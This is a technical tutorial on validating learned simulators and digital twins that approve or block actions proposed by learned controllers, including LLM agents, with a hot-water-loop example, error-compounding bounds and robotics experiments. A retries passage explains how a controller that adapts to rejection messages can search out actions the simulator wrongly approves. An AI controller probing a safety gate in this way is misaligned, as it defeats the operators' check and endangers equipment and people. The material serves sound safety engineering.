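# Validating learned simulators that approve or block a learned controller's actions

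## What a simulator gate does and what "accurate enough" means

A simulator gate is a rule that lets an action reach real equipment only if a simulation of that action stays within stated limits. The action usually comes from a learned controller, such as a neural network trained by trial and error or a language model that suggests operating changes. Control engineers call the equipment the plant, whether it is a boiler, a robot or a mobile phone network. The simulator may consist of physical equations, but it can also be learned, meaning that engineers fitted a model to recorded data to predict how the plant responds to actions. A simulator that is kept in step with one particular installation by live measurements is usually called a digital twin.

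Simulator gates are attractive because nobody can tell what a neural network will do in every condition by reading it, and testing it on a real boiler is expensive and possibly dangerous, while a bad action in a simulator does no harm. But a learned simulator can fail for the same reasons as a learned controller, and often in the same conditions, because both may be trained on the same plant records.

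### From proposal to action

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for process plants in which a language model proposes how to recover from a fault, for example by lowering an inlet flow. The gate copies the plant's current state into the digital twin and simulates the proposed action there. It then checks the predicted trajectory against acceptance criteria that cover how long the plant would spend in an unsafe condition, how soon it would reach a safe one, whether the recovery would last, and whether a valve or pump would hit the end of its range. An action that passes goes to the plant. If it fails, the gate sends the reason back to the language model, which tries again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. Checks that need less computation can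 catch a proposal that names a valve the plant does not have, but they miss a plausible temperature target that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full capacity.

Take a loop of hot water with a heater, a pump and a limit of 80°C. Every five minutes a learned controller proposes a heater power and a pump speed. The simulator starts from the measured temperature and predicts the temperature one minute later; that prediction becomes the input for the next minute, and so on for 60 minutes. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout, and its length (here 60 steps, or one hour) is the horizon. Write T₁ to T₆₀ for the predicted temperatures and m for a safety margin in degrees. The gate's rule is then:

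approve if max(T₁, …, T₆₀) ≤ 80 − m

Otherwise the fallback applies: heater off, pump at full speed.

The simulator predicts a full hour, even though each action stands for only five minutes, because hot metal in the heater keeps warming the water after the power drops. An action can therefore commit the loop to a high temperature well after the next decision. The rollout needs some assumption about what happens from minute 6 onwards, and the simplest is that the proposed settings hold for the whole hour. This assumption is cautious when the proposed action adds heat, and too lenient when the action cuts heat and the controller reverses the cut five minutes later.

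A gate with a simulator can also compare candidate actions with one another before any of them runs, as Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) note in *OperAItor*, a benchmark built around a simulated chemical plant. That matters once a fault is under way. If the water would otherwise reach 84°C, a rule that rejects every trajectory above 80°C would block even an action that would hold the peak to 81°C. The physical system also keeps changing while the simulation runs, so *Darpan* (2026), a twin framework for distributed computing systems, checks the chosen action again against the current physical state just before execution. A rejection at this stage can trigger a new snapshot and a new round of candidates.

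### Approving a controller and approving an action

The water-loop gate checks one action at a time while the plant runs. Engineers can also use a simulator to evaluate a whole controller before deployment. They run the controller in simulation from many starting conditions and release it if it stays within the limits. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes one such simulator, which researchers use to train and evaluate AI agents for air traffic control.

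The two uses place different demands on the simulator. A gate on single actions gets a new measurement every five minutes, so prediction errors can accumulate for at most an hour, but it must produce a result before the next decision is due. Approval of a whole controller can take all night, but its simulations may run for a simulated day or more with no measurement to correct them. The controller also reacts to the simulated temperatures, so a small error changes its next action, which changes the simulated temperatures again. The engineers have therefore tested the combination of controller and simulator. The airspace paper leaves open whether the twin and the agents need separate or joint assurance, because new behaviour might emerge from their interaction.

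A related distinction concerns how the plant is run. In closed-loop operation, measurements lead to the next action with no person in between. In open-loop operation something breaks that link: the controller's output appears on a screen and an operator decides, or engineers merely compare it with what the operators did. Project Bluebird, the collaboration behind the airspace twin, aims to hold a live shadow trial, according to Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*; in a shadow trial an agent follows real traffic without controlling it. (Engineers use the same word for predictions. A rollout is an open-loop prediction, because no measurement corrects it after the start.)

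Open-loop records are a limited test of a simulator because they contain only the states that the operators allowed. If the operators always kept the water below 72°C and the new controller tends to set it to 78°C, the simulator will have to make predictions at temperatures for which it has little or no data. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the data were collected and those in which the model is used.

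### Four outcomes, and why the average error hides the worst one

Each verdict of the gate meets one of two facts about the plant, which gives four outcomes.

| | The loop would stay below 80°C | The loop would cross 80°C |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate approves** | Correct approval | False approval |
| **Gate rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A rejected action does not run, so the operating records don't show whether rejecting it was correct. An operator can discover a false approval from its consequences, but can discover a false rejection only by deliberately running rejected actions or by trusting another model. False rejections still matter. A gate that rejects everything has no false approvals but is useless, and Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an over-strict validator can block an intervention that would have prevented a shutdown. They conclude that the share of accepted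 proposals is a poor measure of a gate, which should be judged by how the plant behaves with it in place.

Simulator developers more often report an average prediction error, which can be low even when the gate blocks none of the dangerous proposals. Suppose that engineers check the simulator on 1,000 proposals. In 980 of them, the loop stays well below the 80°C limit and the predicted peak is off by 0.3°C. The other 20 combine high heater power with a slow pump, which is rare in the training data. For these, the simulator predicts a peak of 77.5°C, but the loop would reach 80.5°C. The average error is 0.35°C and 98% of the verdicts are correct, yet the gate approves all 20 dangerous proposals. A safety margin of 2°C would not have stopped any of them. A margin of 3°C would have stopped them all, but it would also have rejected every harmless proposal with a predicted peak between 77 and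 80°C. The engineers would have had to examine those 20 cases separately to know that 3°C was the right margin.

The numbers are invented, but a real plant would likely show the same pattern. An error of a few degrees doesn't change the gate's decision when the temperature is far from the limit, but an error of a fraction of a degree can when it is close. Careful operators have also tended to avoid actions that take a plant close to its limits, so the data are sparsest where accuracy matters most.

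Retries add to the problem. If a gate wrongly passes 5% of dangerous proposals and its errors are independent, a controller that submits ten dangerous proposals in a row has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The errors will seldom be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A controller that adjusts its proposals in response to rejection messages is in effect searching for actions the simulator will accept, including actions whose danger the simulator underestimates.

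How much harm a wrong decision does depends on the plant. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones in which a controller boosts the ventilation once carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. One version of the controller read a noisy, drifting sensor, and a reference version read the true simulated value. They disagreed in 2.59% of decisions, split almost evenly between needless boosts and missed ones, but the time spent above 1,000 parts per million was practically the same. With eight times the drift, they disagreed in 7% of decisions, and the outcomes still barely changed. Errors in opposite directions cancelled, and the air responded slowly, which reduced the effect of much of the remaining error.

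That is a useful warning against assuming that every wrong decision is harmful, but it applies much better to a target that a building may overshoot (even the reference controller spent 41% of the time above the threshold) than to a hard limit. In the water loop, a false rejection in the morning does not undo a false approval at noon. Saad Saoud's experiment also concerned sensor errors and did not involve a predictive gate.

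### Verification, validation and the use in question

Saad Saoud distinguishes verification, which shows that the code does what its author intended, from validation, which shows that the model matches the real system well enough for a stated use. The code passed eleven automated tests, including one confirming that no controller had access to future readings. The model was not validated, because there was no real building to compare it with. Simulated carbon dioxide peaked above 8,000 parts per million and the model of fine dust could give slightly negative concentrations, so Saad Saoud makes no claim about actual buildings.

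Verification can check less of a learned simulator than of one built from equations. Tests can confirm that the water-loop program takes 60 steps, works in degrees Celsius throughout and feeds each prediction back in the right place. But nobody wrote down how heater power turns into temperature, so there is no intended relation to check the fitted numbers against, and only validation can test them. Some experiments remove the need for validation by design. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz use the same model for plant and twin so they can compare validators without any mismatch between the two. Such an experiment can reveal a bad rule or too short a horizon, but not a bad simulator.

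"Well enough for a stated use" is hard to judge because the same simulator can be good enough for one decision and unfit for another. A simulator that predicts every temperature 3°C too low will correctly rank two heater schedules by how hot they run the loop, but it can't be used to enforce an 80°C limit until someone finds and corrects the bias. Even a cleaner signal may not help the decision. When Saad Saoud smoothed the sensor readings with a three-sample median, disagreement with the reference controller rose from 2.59% to 6.31% because the smoothed value lagged just as the concentration crossed the threshold.

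The horizon matters as much. If a simulator's prediction were off by 0.1°C after one minute, and every further minute added the same error in the same direction, the rollout would be off by 6°C after an hour. Real errors may grow faster or slower, depending on the plant and the model.

A simulator's validation domain is the range of states, actions and operating conditions in which someone has compared it with the plant. Keane and colleagues are unusually explicit about theirs. They are preparing an assurance case for the airspace twin, a structured argument that supports a top-level claim with evidence. Their claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy here means matching recorded data to within a chosen threshold on a chosen metric. Fidelity means realism, or whether the twin includes the relevant components in enough detail and obeys physical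 laws. The case covers civil traffic between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, and the busier airspace below, where London's arrivals and departures mix, appears only in simplified form. Because the twin is used for training and development, the team argues that it is accurate, not that it is safe, and they do not yet claim to have shown its accuracy.

*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) turns the same idea into a routine for computer networks. Before testing, the user picks the metrics that matter for the intended use, sets a tolerance for each, and decides which runs will count as failed and be excluded, so that no one can discard awkward runs later. The user then runs the same test on the network and the twin at the same time, logs every command, and reports whether the twin met each tolerance. The blueprint offers the median and the 95th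 percentile as example statistics, but both equal 0.3°C in the water-loop test above, because the 20 dangerous cases make up only 2% of the total and affect neither. A gate needs a measure tied to its verdicts. *OpenTwin* (2026), a gate for mobile networks, links false approvals to cases in which the outcome falls outside the range the gate predicted, so their rate can be bounded statistically.

### A mandatory twin for data centres

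Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, proposes a gate on a much larger scale. The system decides which data centre runs each AI workload and which optical links carry its traffic. Every five to fifteen minutes, an optimiser picks a plan that stays within limits on power, carbon intensity, water and delay. Its linear equations leave out heat transients, power spikes and signal quality on the fibre, so a digital twin simulates each plan before anything changes. The twin checks that the cooling can cope in the current weather, that the transformers and backup supplies can handle the power fluctuations, that the routing doesn't congest shared links, and that the plan complies with rules on where data may go. If a check fails, the optimiser excludes that plan and solves again. If time runs out, the workloads stay where they are and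 the system alerts an operator.

Cruzes calls the twin "a mandatory safety check" and writes that the physical infrastructure "is never exposed to an unvalidated action". That is true by construction if a validated action is one that the twin has passed, but Cruzes says little about whether the twin itself has been validated. The description of the twin omits the tolerance for prediction error, the length of the rollout and whether the model is learned. The evaluation covers three scenarios with five to eight sites, and Cruzes describes the results as comparative and qualitative. The reported solving times, at most 60 seconds in a 300-second cycle, are for the optimiser alone; the twin's simulations and any retries take additional time. The paper's stated limitations include migration costs, unreliable carbon data and dependence on outside cloud providers, but not error in the twin.

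A companion paper by the same author, *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), gives more detail. An action that passes receives a "validation certificate", and the differences between predicted and measured outcomes go back to the twin so that engineers can detect drift, the gradual divergence of model and equipment. For example, if someone replaces a cooling unit and the twin still contains the old one, the operator goes on relying on an inaccurate model without knowing it. Cruzes lists model drift and coordination failure as the primary failure modes of this kind of automation. Comparing predictions with outcomes is a sensible remedy, but only approved actions produce comparisons, so there will be far fewer for unusual plans than for routine ones.

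The fallback of leaving the workloads where they are is harmless on an ordinary day, but in a heatwave the existing placement may be what is overheating the site. A gate that rejects every alternative, rightly or wrongly, then keeps the workloads in that placement.

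## How one-step error grows over a horizon: the theory

Developers of learned simulators usually measure one-step error. They give the simulator a recorded state and action and compare its prediction with the next recorded state. A gate depends on whole rollouts, in which each prediction after the first starts from the previous prediction instead of a measurement. Over an hour-long rollout, a small one-step error can stay small or grow until the predictions are useless, depending mostly on whether the model shrinks or enlarges differences in its input.

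### From one minute to an hour

The true water temperature at minute t is x(t), and the predicted temperature is x̂(t). From a temperature x and an action a, the plant produces the next temperature f(x, a), while the learned simulator predicts f̂(x, a). Both start from the same temperature and receive the same actions. The rollout error is e(t) = |x̂(t) − x(t)|.

To see how this error changes in a minute, imagine giving the simulator the true temperature at minute t. It would then predict f̂(x(t), a(t)), which differs from the plant's next temperature only by the one-step error. Let ε be the largest value of that error on states the plant really visits. The rollout's own prediction is f̂(x̂(t), a(t)), which differs from the corrected one because the simulator started from the wrong temperature. Let L be the largest factor by which the model multiplies a difference in temperature over one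 step. This second part of the error is then at most L·e(t), and adding the two parts gives

e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + ε

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If the rollout starts from the exact temperature, the error is at most ε after one step and ε + Lε after two. After H steps,

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

When L is below 1, the terms shrink and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the rollout. When L equals 1, the total is Hε, which grows linearly with H. When L is above 1, the total is ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially with H. Song, Wang and Li (2026) give this bound in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* as one reason for avoiding step-by-step rollouts when they train robots.

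Suppose that the water-loop simulator is never off by more than 0.05°C after one minute. The bound on its error, in degrees, is then:

| L | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.05 | 0.28 | 1.65 | 17.7 |

After five minutes the three cases are nearly the same, so a short test would not tell them apart.

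An L of 0.95 fits a loop that loses heat to its surroundings, since water that starts a degree warmer also cools faster. In a perfectly insulated loop, the extra degree stays and L is 1. L exceeds 1 only if extra heat produces still more heat, as in a chemical reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), a paper on long-range prediction, treats values above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots doing "contact-rich manipulation", where a small difference in position decides whether a finger touches an object.

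If ε and L hold, a safety margin as large as the bound rules out false approvals caused by prediction error. For the one-hour rollout, that margin is about 1°C at L = 0.95 and 3°C at L = 1. At L = 1.05, the gate would have to reject every action with a predicted peak above 62.3°C, so the loop could hardly run.

The same arithmetic gives the longest rollout that a fixed margin can cover. With a 2°C margin, the limit is 22 minutes at L = 1.05 and 40 minutes at L = 1, and there is no limit at L = 0.95. Halving the one-step error doubles the limit to 80 minutes at L = 1 but raises it only to 32 minutes at L = 1.05. Reducing one-step error with more training data therefore extends the horizon less if the model amplifies differences (L > 1).

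Error in the starting measurement also carries through the rollout. A sensor that is off by 0.2°C adds Lᴴ times that amount to the final error. After an hour, this is about 0.01°C at L = 0.95 but 3.7°C at L = 1.05.

The derivation used the learned model's L. Splitting the error the other way uses the plant's L instead. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the smaller of the two constants gives a valid bound, assuming the one-step error is small for every state and action. With the plant's L, ε has to hold at the temperatures the simulator predicts, which the plant may never have reached, whereas with the model's L it has to hold only at the temperatures the plant passes through, which engineers can measure. So a team that has tested its simulator only on plant records needs to know how strongly the simulator amplifies differences,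 even if it knows the plant is stable.

### Steady errors and random ones

The error can equal the bound. Asadi and colleagues give an example in which the plant multiplies its state by K at every step, and the model does the same but adds a constant Δ. The error after n steps is Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). Similarly, a simulator of an insulated water loop that predicts each minute's temperature change 0.05°C too low will be 3°C too low after an hour.

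Usually the error is smaller, mainly because one-step errors don't all have the same sign. Suppose each minute's error is +0.05°C or −0.05°C with equal probability, independent of the others. At L = 1 the errors add up, and because they are independent with zero mean, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The typical (root-mean-square) error after H steps is therefore 0.05 × √H, or about 0.39°C after an hour instead of 3°C. In about 1% of rollouts, the prediction is at least 1°C too low at some point during the hour. The typical error after an hour still depends on L. It is 0.16°C at L = 0.95 and 2.9°C at L = 1.05.

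A small steady bias soon outgrows much larger noise. If the simulator at L = 1 has random errors of 0.05°C and a bias of 0.01°C each minute, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise after 25 minutes. After an hour, the bias contributes 0.6°C and the noise 0.39°C. The bias would be hard to notice in a one-step test because it raises the root-mean-square error only from 0.050 to 0.051°C. A developer who wants accurate hour-long rollouts should therefore check the average signed error separately in each operating region. A model fitted by least squares can have an average error close to zero over all the records but still predict consistently too low when the heater is high and the pump slow, and a rollout may spend its whole hour in that region.

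Biases of this kind often come from something the simulator can't observe. If there is no sensor on the heater's hot metal, for example, the same water temperature can be followed by quite different temperatures later. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for linear systems. It compares a one-step model applied repeatedly with a direct model, which fits a separate predictor to the data for each future step. When the measurements contain the full state, the one-step model has lower error given plenty of data, because the direct model has many more parameters to estimate. When part of the state is hidden and the model ignores this, the direct model can have much less bias. The paper finds similar trade-offs when the predictors are used for closed-loop control.

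Direct prediction avoids the recursion by mapping the current state and the next K actions straight to the state at step K, so the only error is that of this single mapping. *Beyond Myopic World Models* finds direct prediction tighter than the rollout bound whenever its error is below ε(1 + L + … + Lᴷ⁻¹). The paper also notes that the mapping can become harder to learn as K grows. A gate needs to check the highest temperature during the hour, and a model that predicts only the final temperature would miss a peak at minute 25. Song and colleagues' model returns the whole sequence of future states in one pass, which would suit a gate better, although they use it to train a controller.

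Apart from the sign of the errors, the bound tends to be loose because ε and L are both worst cases, and the worst one-step error need not occur where amplification is strongest. With several state variables, the error would also have to point in the direction that the model stretches most to reach the bound. If a simulator reads the last two temperatures, this minute's newest reading becomes next minute's older one. Any error in it is still present in full after one step, so L, measured on the pair of readings, can't be below 1 even for a loop that cools quickly. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) derives the same recursion for a robot-planning model and makes the related point that L must cover this whole update. It describes its constants as conditional on the rollouts considered and doesn't claim to have measured them for the model as a whole.

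Multiplying the upper limits for a neural network's layers gives a simple upper limit on L for the whole network. Asadi and colleagues describe how to do this and how to keep the result small during training by capping the network's weights. They trained controllers inside such models for two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, and tested them on the original tasks. An intermediate cap worked best. A tight cap limits amplification but can also prevent the model from fitting the plant, which raises ε. This could be dangerous for a gate. If a reactor amplifies small differences by a factor of 1.05 a minute and the developer forces the model's L below 1, its rollouts will look stable just when the reactor starts to run away.

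### How the controller changes L

So far the actions have been fixed in advance. In a rollout of a complete controller, they depend on the predicted temperatures, which changes L.

For example, one kilowatt of heater power might warm the water in an insulated loop by 0.1°C per minute. With fixed power, L is 1. With a controller that lowers the power by 0.5 kW for each degree the water warms, L falls to 0.95. If the simulated water is 1°C too warm, the simulated heater gets 0.5 kW less than the real one, and the gap shrinks to 0.95°C after a minute. A controller that raised the power by 0.5 kW per degree would increase L to 1.05. A neural network might learn such a rule by accident over part of its range, for example from records in which hot water coincided with high demand.

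The same one-step error therefore leads to a bound after an hour of 0.95°C with one controller and 17.7°C with the other. A controller can also make the gap grow by reacting too strongly in the right direction. At 25 kW per degree, a gap of 1°C becomes −1.5°C after one minute and 2.25°C after two.

In general the sensitivity of one step in closed loop is

∂f̂/∂x + (∂f̂/∂a)·(∂π/∂x)

where π is the controller's rule for choosing an action from a state. The first term is the effect of the state itself and the second is the effect that passes through the controller. Song and colleagues derive this expression for another purpose, to explain why training signals explode or vanish when they pass back through a long rollout, but the same products govern the growth of prediction errors. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) turns the idea into a bound on the difference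 in a controller's total reward between plant and model. The bound rises with the controller's own sensitivity to the state, and again with the factor by which model and controller together stretch or shrink differences.

So testing the simulator alone can't determine L for controllers that don't exist yet. Feedback lowers L only while the controller can still turn the heater down in response to a warmer prediction. Once the heater is off, a warmer prediction no longer changes the action, and L returns to 1. In the water loop this happens in the hottest states, which are the ones the gate is meant to check.

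### From degrees to probabilities

Some simulators predict a distribution over next states instead of a single value, and the gate compares the probability of an abnormal event with a permitted level. The basic result for this case is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for a learner exploring an unknown environment. Its usual measure of one-step error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the simulator predicts a 0.2% probability that the pump trips in the next minute and the true probability is 0.3%, the total variation is at least 0.001.

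Suppose that the total variation between the predicted and true next-state distributions is at most ε from every state. Let plant and simulator start together. Because their distributions overlap by at least 1 − ε, one can draw their next states jointly so that they coincide with at least that probability. After H steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An abnormal event can happen in one and not in the other only if they have separated, so

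|true probability − predicted probability| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε

For ε = 0.001 and 60 steps, Hε is 6% and the sharper expression gives 5.8%. If the simulator predicts a 1% chance of crossing 80°C within the hour, the true chance could be almost 7%. Even if the simulator predicts no crossings, this bound gives no assurance to an operator who can accept only one crossing in 1,000 such hours. To give that assurance, ε would have to be about 0.000017, and a test would need a very large number of observed steps to show this.

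*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the sharper form for the distribution of states at a given step. The result also covers crossings at any time during the hour if one treats "has crossed 80°C" as a state that the loop can't leave. Older proofs add the full error at every step, as if no probability had already been misplaced. At 2,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the simple bound is a meaningless 200%, while the sharper one is 86%.

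Lobel and Parr also show that their bound can't be improved, using two systems with two states each. In the first system, the first state always leads back to itself. In the second, it leads to the second state with a small probability at every step. To apply this to a gate, suppose the first system is the simulator, the second system is the plant, and the second state is abnormal. If the plant has a 0.001 probability of entering the abnormal state every minute, the true risk over an hour is 5.8%, but no rollout of the simulator will ever reach that state.

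Much of the literature is about choosing actions to maximize reward, so it states the lemma for summed reward. There the error grows with H², because a separation between plant and simulator at minute 10 can make the comparison wrong for all of the remaining 50 minutes. If the reward is 1 for every minute below the limit, the finite-horizon form that Lobel and Parr give allows the expected total to be off by up to εH(H − 1)/2, or 1.77 minutes in the example. Their sharper version gives 1.74. The error from a wrong reward function grows only in proportion to H, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same difference for models that represent a system as a network of connected parts. The largest possible total also grows with H, so the error as a share of that total grows more slowly than H², and is about 3% in the example. For a gate, the version about events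 matters more, since a single minute above 80°C counts as a failure.

### When total variation is no help

Most learned simulators of physical equipment predict a single value rather than a distribution. If such a model predicts 71.30°C and the water reaches 71.31°C, the total variation is 1, its maximum, because the two values differ. It would also be 1 if the water reached 95°C. The lemma then gives an uninformative bound of 100% from the first step.

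In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) suggests that this mismatch may explain why practitioners complain that errors in learned models accumulate badly, even though theory suggests they accumulate no faster than in rival methods. Developers typically train a model to output a single next state by minimising its squared distance from the recorded one. This doesn't make the total variation small, so the theorem never applied to their models. On Jiang's reading, the problem lies less in how errors accumulate than in the one-step error, which is small in squared distance but not in the total variation that the theorem uses.

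Asadi and colleagues fix this by measuring error with the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand has to move to turn one pile into the other. They take a plant that randomly adds or subtracts a constant, c₁, and a model that randomly adds or subtracts another, c₂. If the constants differ at all, total variation is 1 and another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, which is small when the model is nearly right. With this distance in place of the absolute error, the sum ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) also bounds the error for random plants, given a fixed sequence of actions. When neither the plant nor the model is random, this bound reduces to the recursion for the water loop.

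A small Wasserstein distance is reassuring only if nearby states have similar consequences. Asadi and colleagues checked this on 100,000 pairs of small random systems and models. The Wasserstein error tracked the error in predicted reward better than the other measures did when the reward rose steadily with the state's number, but it had no advantage when the rewards were random. A hard limit, such as 80°C, poses the same problem because 79.99°C is acceptable and 80.01°C is a violation.

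A safety margin gets round the jump at the limit. If the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true temperature distributions at some minute is δ, then for any margin m

P(true temperature > 80) ≤ P(predicted temperature > 80 − m) + δ/m

because the two temperatures can differ by m or more with probability at most δ/m. With δ = 0.1°C and a margin of 2°C, the extra allowance is 5% for that one minute. Sixty such allowances add up to more than 100%, so for a whole hour the bound is again empty unless δ is far smaller. Gate designers who need a useful probability have to obtain it from recorded errors, which is a matter for statistics.

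### A new controller visits new states

All these bounds take ε as given, and engineers estimate it from data that an earlier controller or human operator produced. Jiang's version of the simulation lemma replaces the worst-case error with an average, which is a big improvement, but the average is over the states and actions that the new controller would produce on the real plant. Engineers would need data from those states and actions to estimate it, and nobody has such data before the new controller runs.

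The average error in the records still gives a bound for the new controller if the records cover its behaviour. If no kind of state is more than C times as common under the new controller as in the records, the average error under the new controller is at most C times the recorded average. For example, suppose the average total-variation error in the records is 0.001, all of it from the hot states that make up 1% of the data. The average error within those states is then 0.1. A new controller that spends 20% of its time there has an average error of 0.02, twenty times the recorded average, and over 60 steps the bound on the error in the event probability rises from 6% to 120%. If the new controller runs at 78°C and the records stop at 72°C, C is infinite and the recorded average gives no bound.

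Accumulated error depends on the controller, so an estimate of it goes out of date whenever the controller learns. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second model to estimate the simulator's error over several steps and uses the estimate to choose how far ahead to plan. Retraining this second model after every change to the controller would take a lot of computation, so one option in the paper is to estimate the error for a hypothetical controller that always acts to maximize the simulator's error. This worst-case estimate would also suit a gate whose controller can retry rejected proposals.

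A better learning algorithm can't always solve the problem with the same records, because they may lack the necessary information. For example, two water loops might behave identically up to 72°C, but above 76°C the pump of one starts to draw in vapour and loses flow, so its water heats much faster. If all the records stop at 72°C, they are the same for both loops, so any simulator fitted to them makes the same predictions for both and must be wrong about at least one above 76°C.

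*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a much stronger result of this type for a related problem, in which a learner must copy an expert controller from recorded runs, without knowing the plant's dynamics or running further experiments. In the main theorem, the plants are stable with or without the expert in control, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Even so, for some families of such problems, every smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in operation that exceed the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert, that the learner can't distinguish using the recorded runs. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on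 both, but it would not copy the expert. If the plant may be unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from such records can avoid exponential growth in error.

These theorems are about errors in a controller, so they don't directly give a lower bound for simulators. Both cases share a difficulty, which is that records from one well-behaved controller can fit several plants, and a new controller may be stable on one and unstable on another. A simulator that matches the first plant would approve the new controller even if the real plant is the second. The recursion doesn't exclude this, because the measured ε no longer holds once the real plant drifts away from the recorded states.

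Simchowitz and colleagues also show that simple imitation works, with only limited accumulation of error, if the expert stabilises the plant and the expert's data are sufficiently spread out around its usual path. They also note that a learner who knew the plant's dynamics could avoid the problem, at least in principle. Both points suggest that a plant owner should deliberately vary the operating conditions while collecting data, within safe limits, because years of steady operation at 70°C may contribute surprisingly little.

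### Restarting from the measured state

The water-loop gate takes a new measurement every five minutes and starts a new rollout from it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this kind of return to observed evidence as a useful remedy for compounding error, but stresses that no remedy so far eliminates it.

Restarting clears the accumulated error, so each rollout begins with only the sensor's error. With ε = 0.05°C, the prediction and the plant differ by at most 0.28°C after five minutes, even at L = 1.05. If the water is repeatedly 0.25°C warmer than predicted at the five-minute comparison, the simulator has a bias of 0.05°C per minute, and an engineer can correct it or widen the margin.

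But each new verdict covers another full hour, and the new rollout can be as wrong as the last one. Restarting protects the plant only while a later action can still undo an earlier mistake. If the gate approves a little too much heat and the next measurement comes while there is still time to cool the loop, the error does no harm. But the heater's metal can hold enough heat that, by the next measurement, it is too late to cool the loop.

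Suppose a proposal heats the metal strongly for five minutes, and the simulator predicts a peak of 79.0°C at minute 25. The gate, which has a 1°C margin, approves it. But the simulator predicts 0.05°C too low every minute and L is 1, so the true peak will be 80.25°C. At the next decision the water is only 0.25°C warmer than predicted, which looks minor. By then the heat is already in the metal, and if even the fallback, with the heater off and the pump at full speed, can't remove it fast enough, the loop will cross the limit whatever the gate decides. A dropped load or a burst safety disc can't be corrected afterward either.

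Shortening the rollout to five minutes would make the predictions more accurate, but the rollout would end before the peak at minute 25. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, notes that a short rollout can be useful without showing that a long-term safety condition holds, because what the model leaves out still affects any decision with later consequences. The rollout has to reach at least as far as the last moment at which an approved action could still cause a violation that nobody can prevent. A gate designer therefore has to judge the simulator's error that far ahead, even if the next measurement is only five minutes away.

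## Laboratory measurements of multi-step prediction error

The bounds do not determine how quickly errors grow in practice. To measure this, researchers start a learned simulator from a recorded state, give it the recorded actions and compare every step of the rollout with what happened. Other experiments measure usefulness by having a controller train or act inside the simulator, then checking how well the result works outside it. Most of this work comes from robotics and games, where data are easy to collect and a wrong prediction harms nobody.

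### The system matters more than the network

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied one ingredient of the problem at a time. Their main test system has a state of three numbers that changes according to

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·a(t) + noise

with random actions a(t). The matrix A has the same number ρ in all three diagonal places, random numbers between −1 and 1 above the diagonal and zeros below it. A disturbance eventually dies out if ρ is below 1 and grows if ρ is above 1. For each value of ρ, the team trained neural networks on 100 runs to predict one step, then rolled them out on 100 other runs.

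When ρ was well below 1, the error soon settled at a steady level rather than compounding, and below 0.25 the exact value of ρ made little difference. As ρ approached 1, accuracy fell quickly. Above 1, the rollouts diverged so fast that the team could not plot the curves.

This fits the recursion from the theory, but it also shows how much a one-step L can overestimate error growth. At ρ = 0.5, a single step can make the largest component of an error up to 2.5 times as large (0.5 plus two random entries of at most 1). A bound with L = 2.5 would grow without limit, yet the measured error levelled off. The growth is temporary because an error in the third component passes into the first and then halves at every step. To find out whether their simulator amplifies errors, developers should therefore follow small differences over many steps.

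Most other factors mattered less. More noise raised the error but didn't make it grow faster over the rollout. Going from 3 state variables to 81 made little difference as long as the team limited the size of the entries of A. On this system, network depth, layer size and the amount of training data had little effect.

The actions were the second-largest cause of error. The team drew a new B for every run, so the network could not predict how strongly or in which direction an action would push the state. Setting B to zero reduced the error about a hundredfold. A simulator trained on records from many similar boilers could have the same problem if its input does not indicate how strongly a particular boiler's valve acts.

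An error curve can level off even when the predictions are poor. In a stable system, the true and predicted states both stay within a limited region, so the error can't exceed the width of that region. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. On the test system, a model that always predicted zero, the resting state, did about as well as the neural network. The equivalent for the water loop would predict 70°C whatever the heater does. Its average error on ordinary records might be low, but as a gate it would approve every action. Any reported error curve should be accompanied by the curve of such a trivial predictor for comparison.

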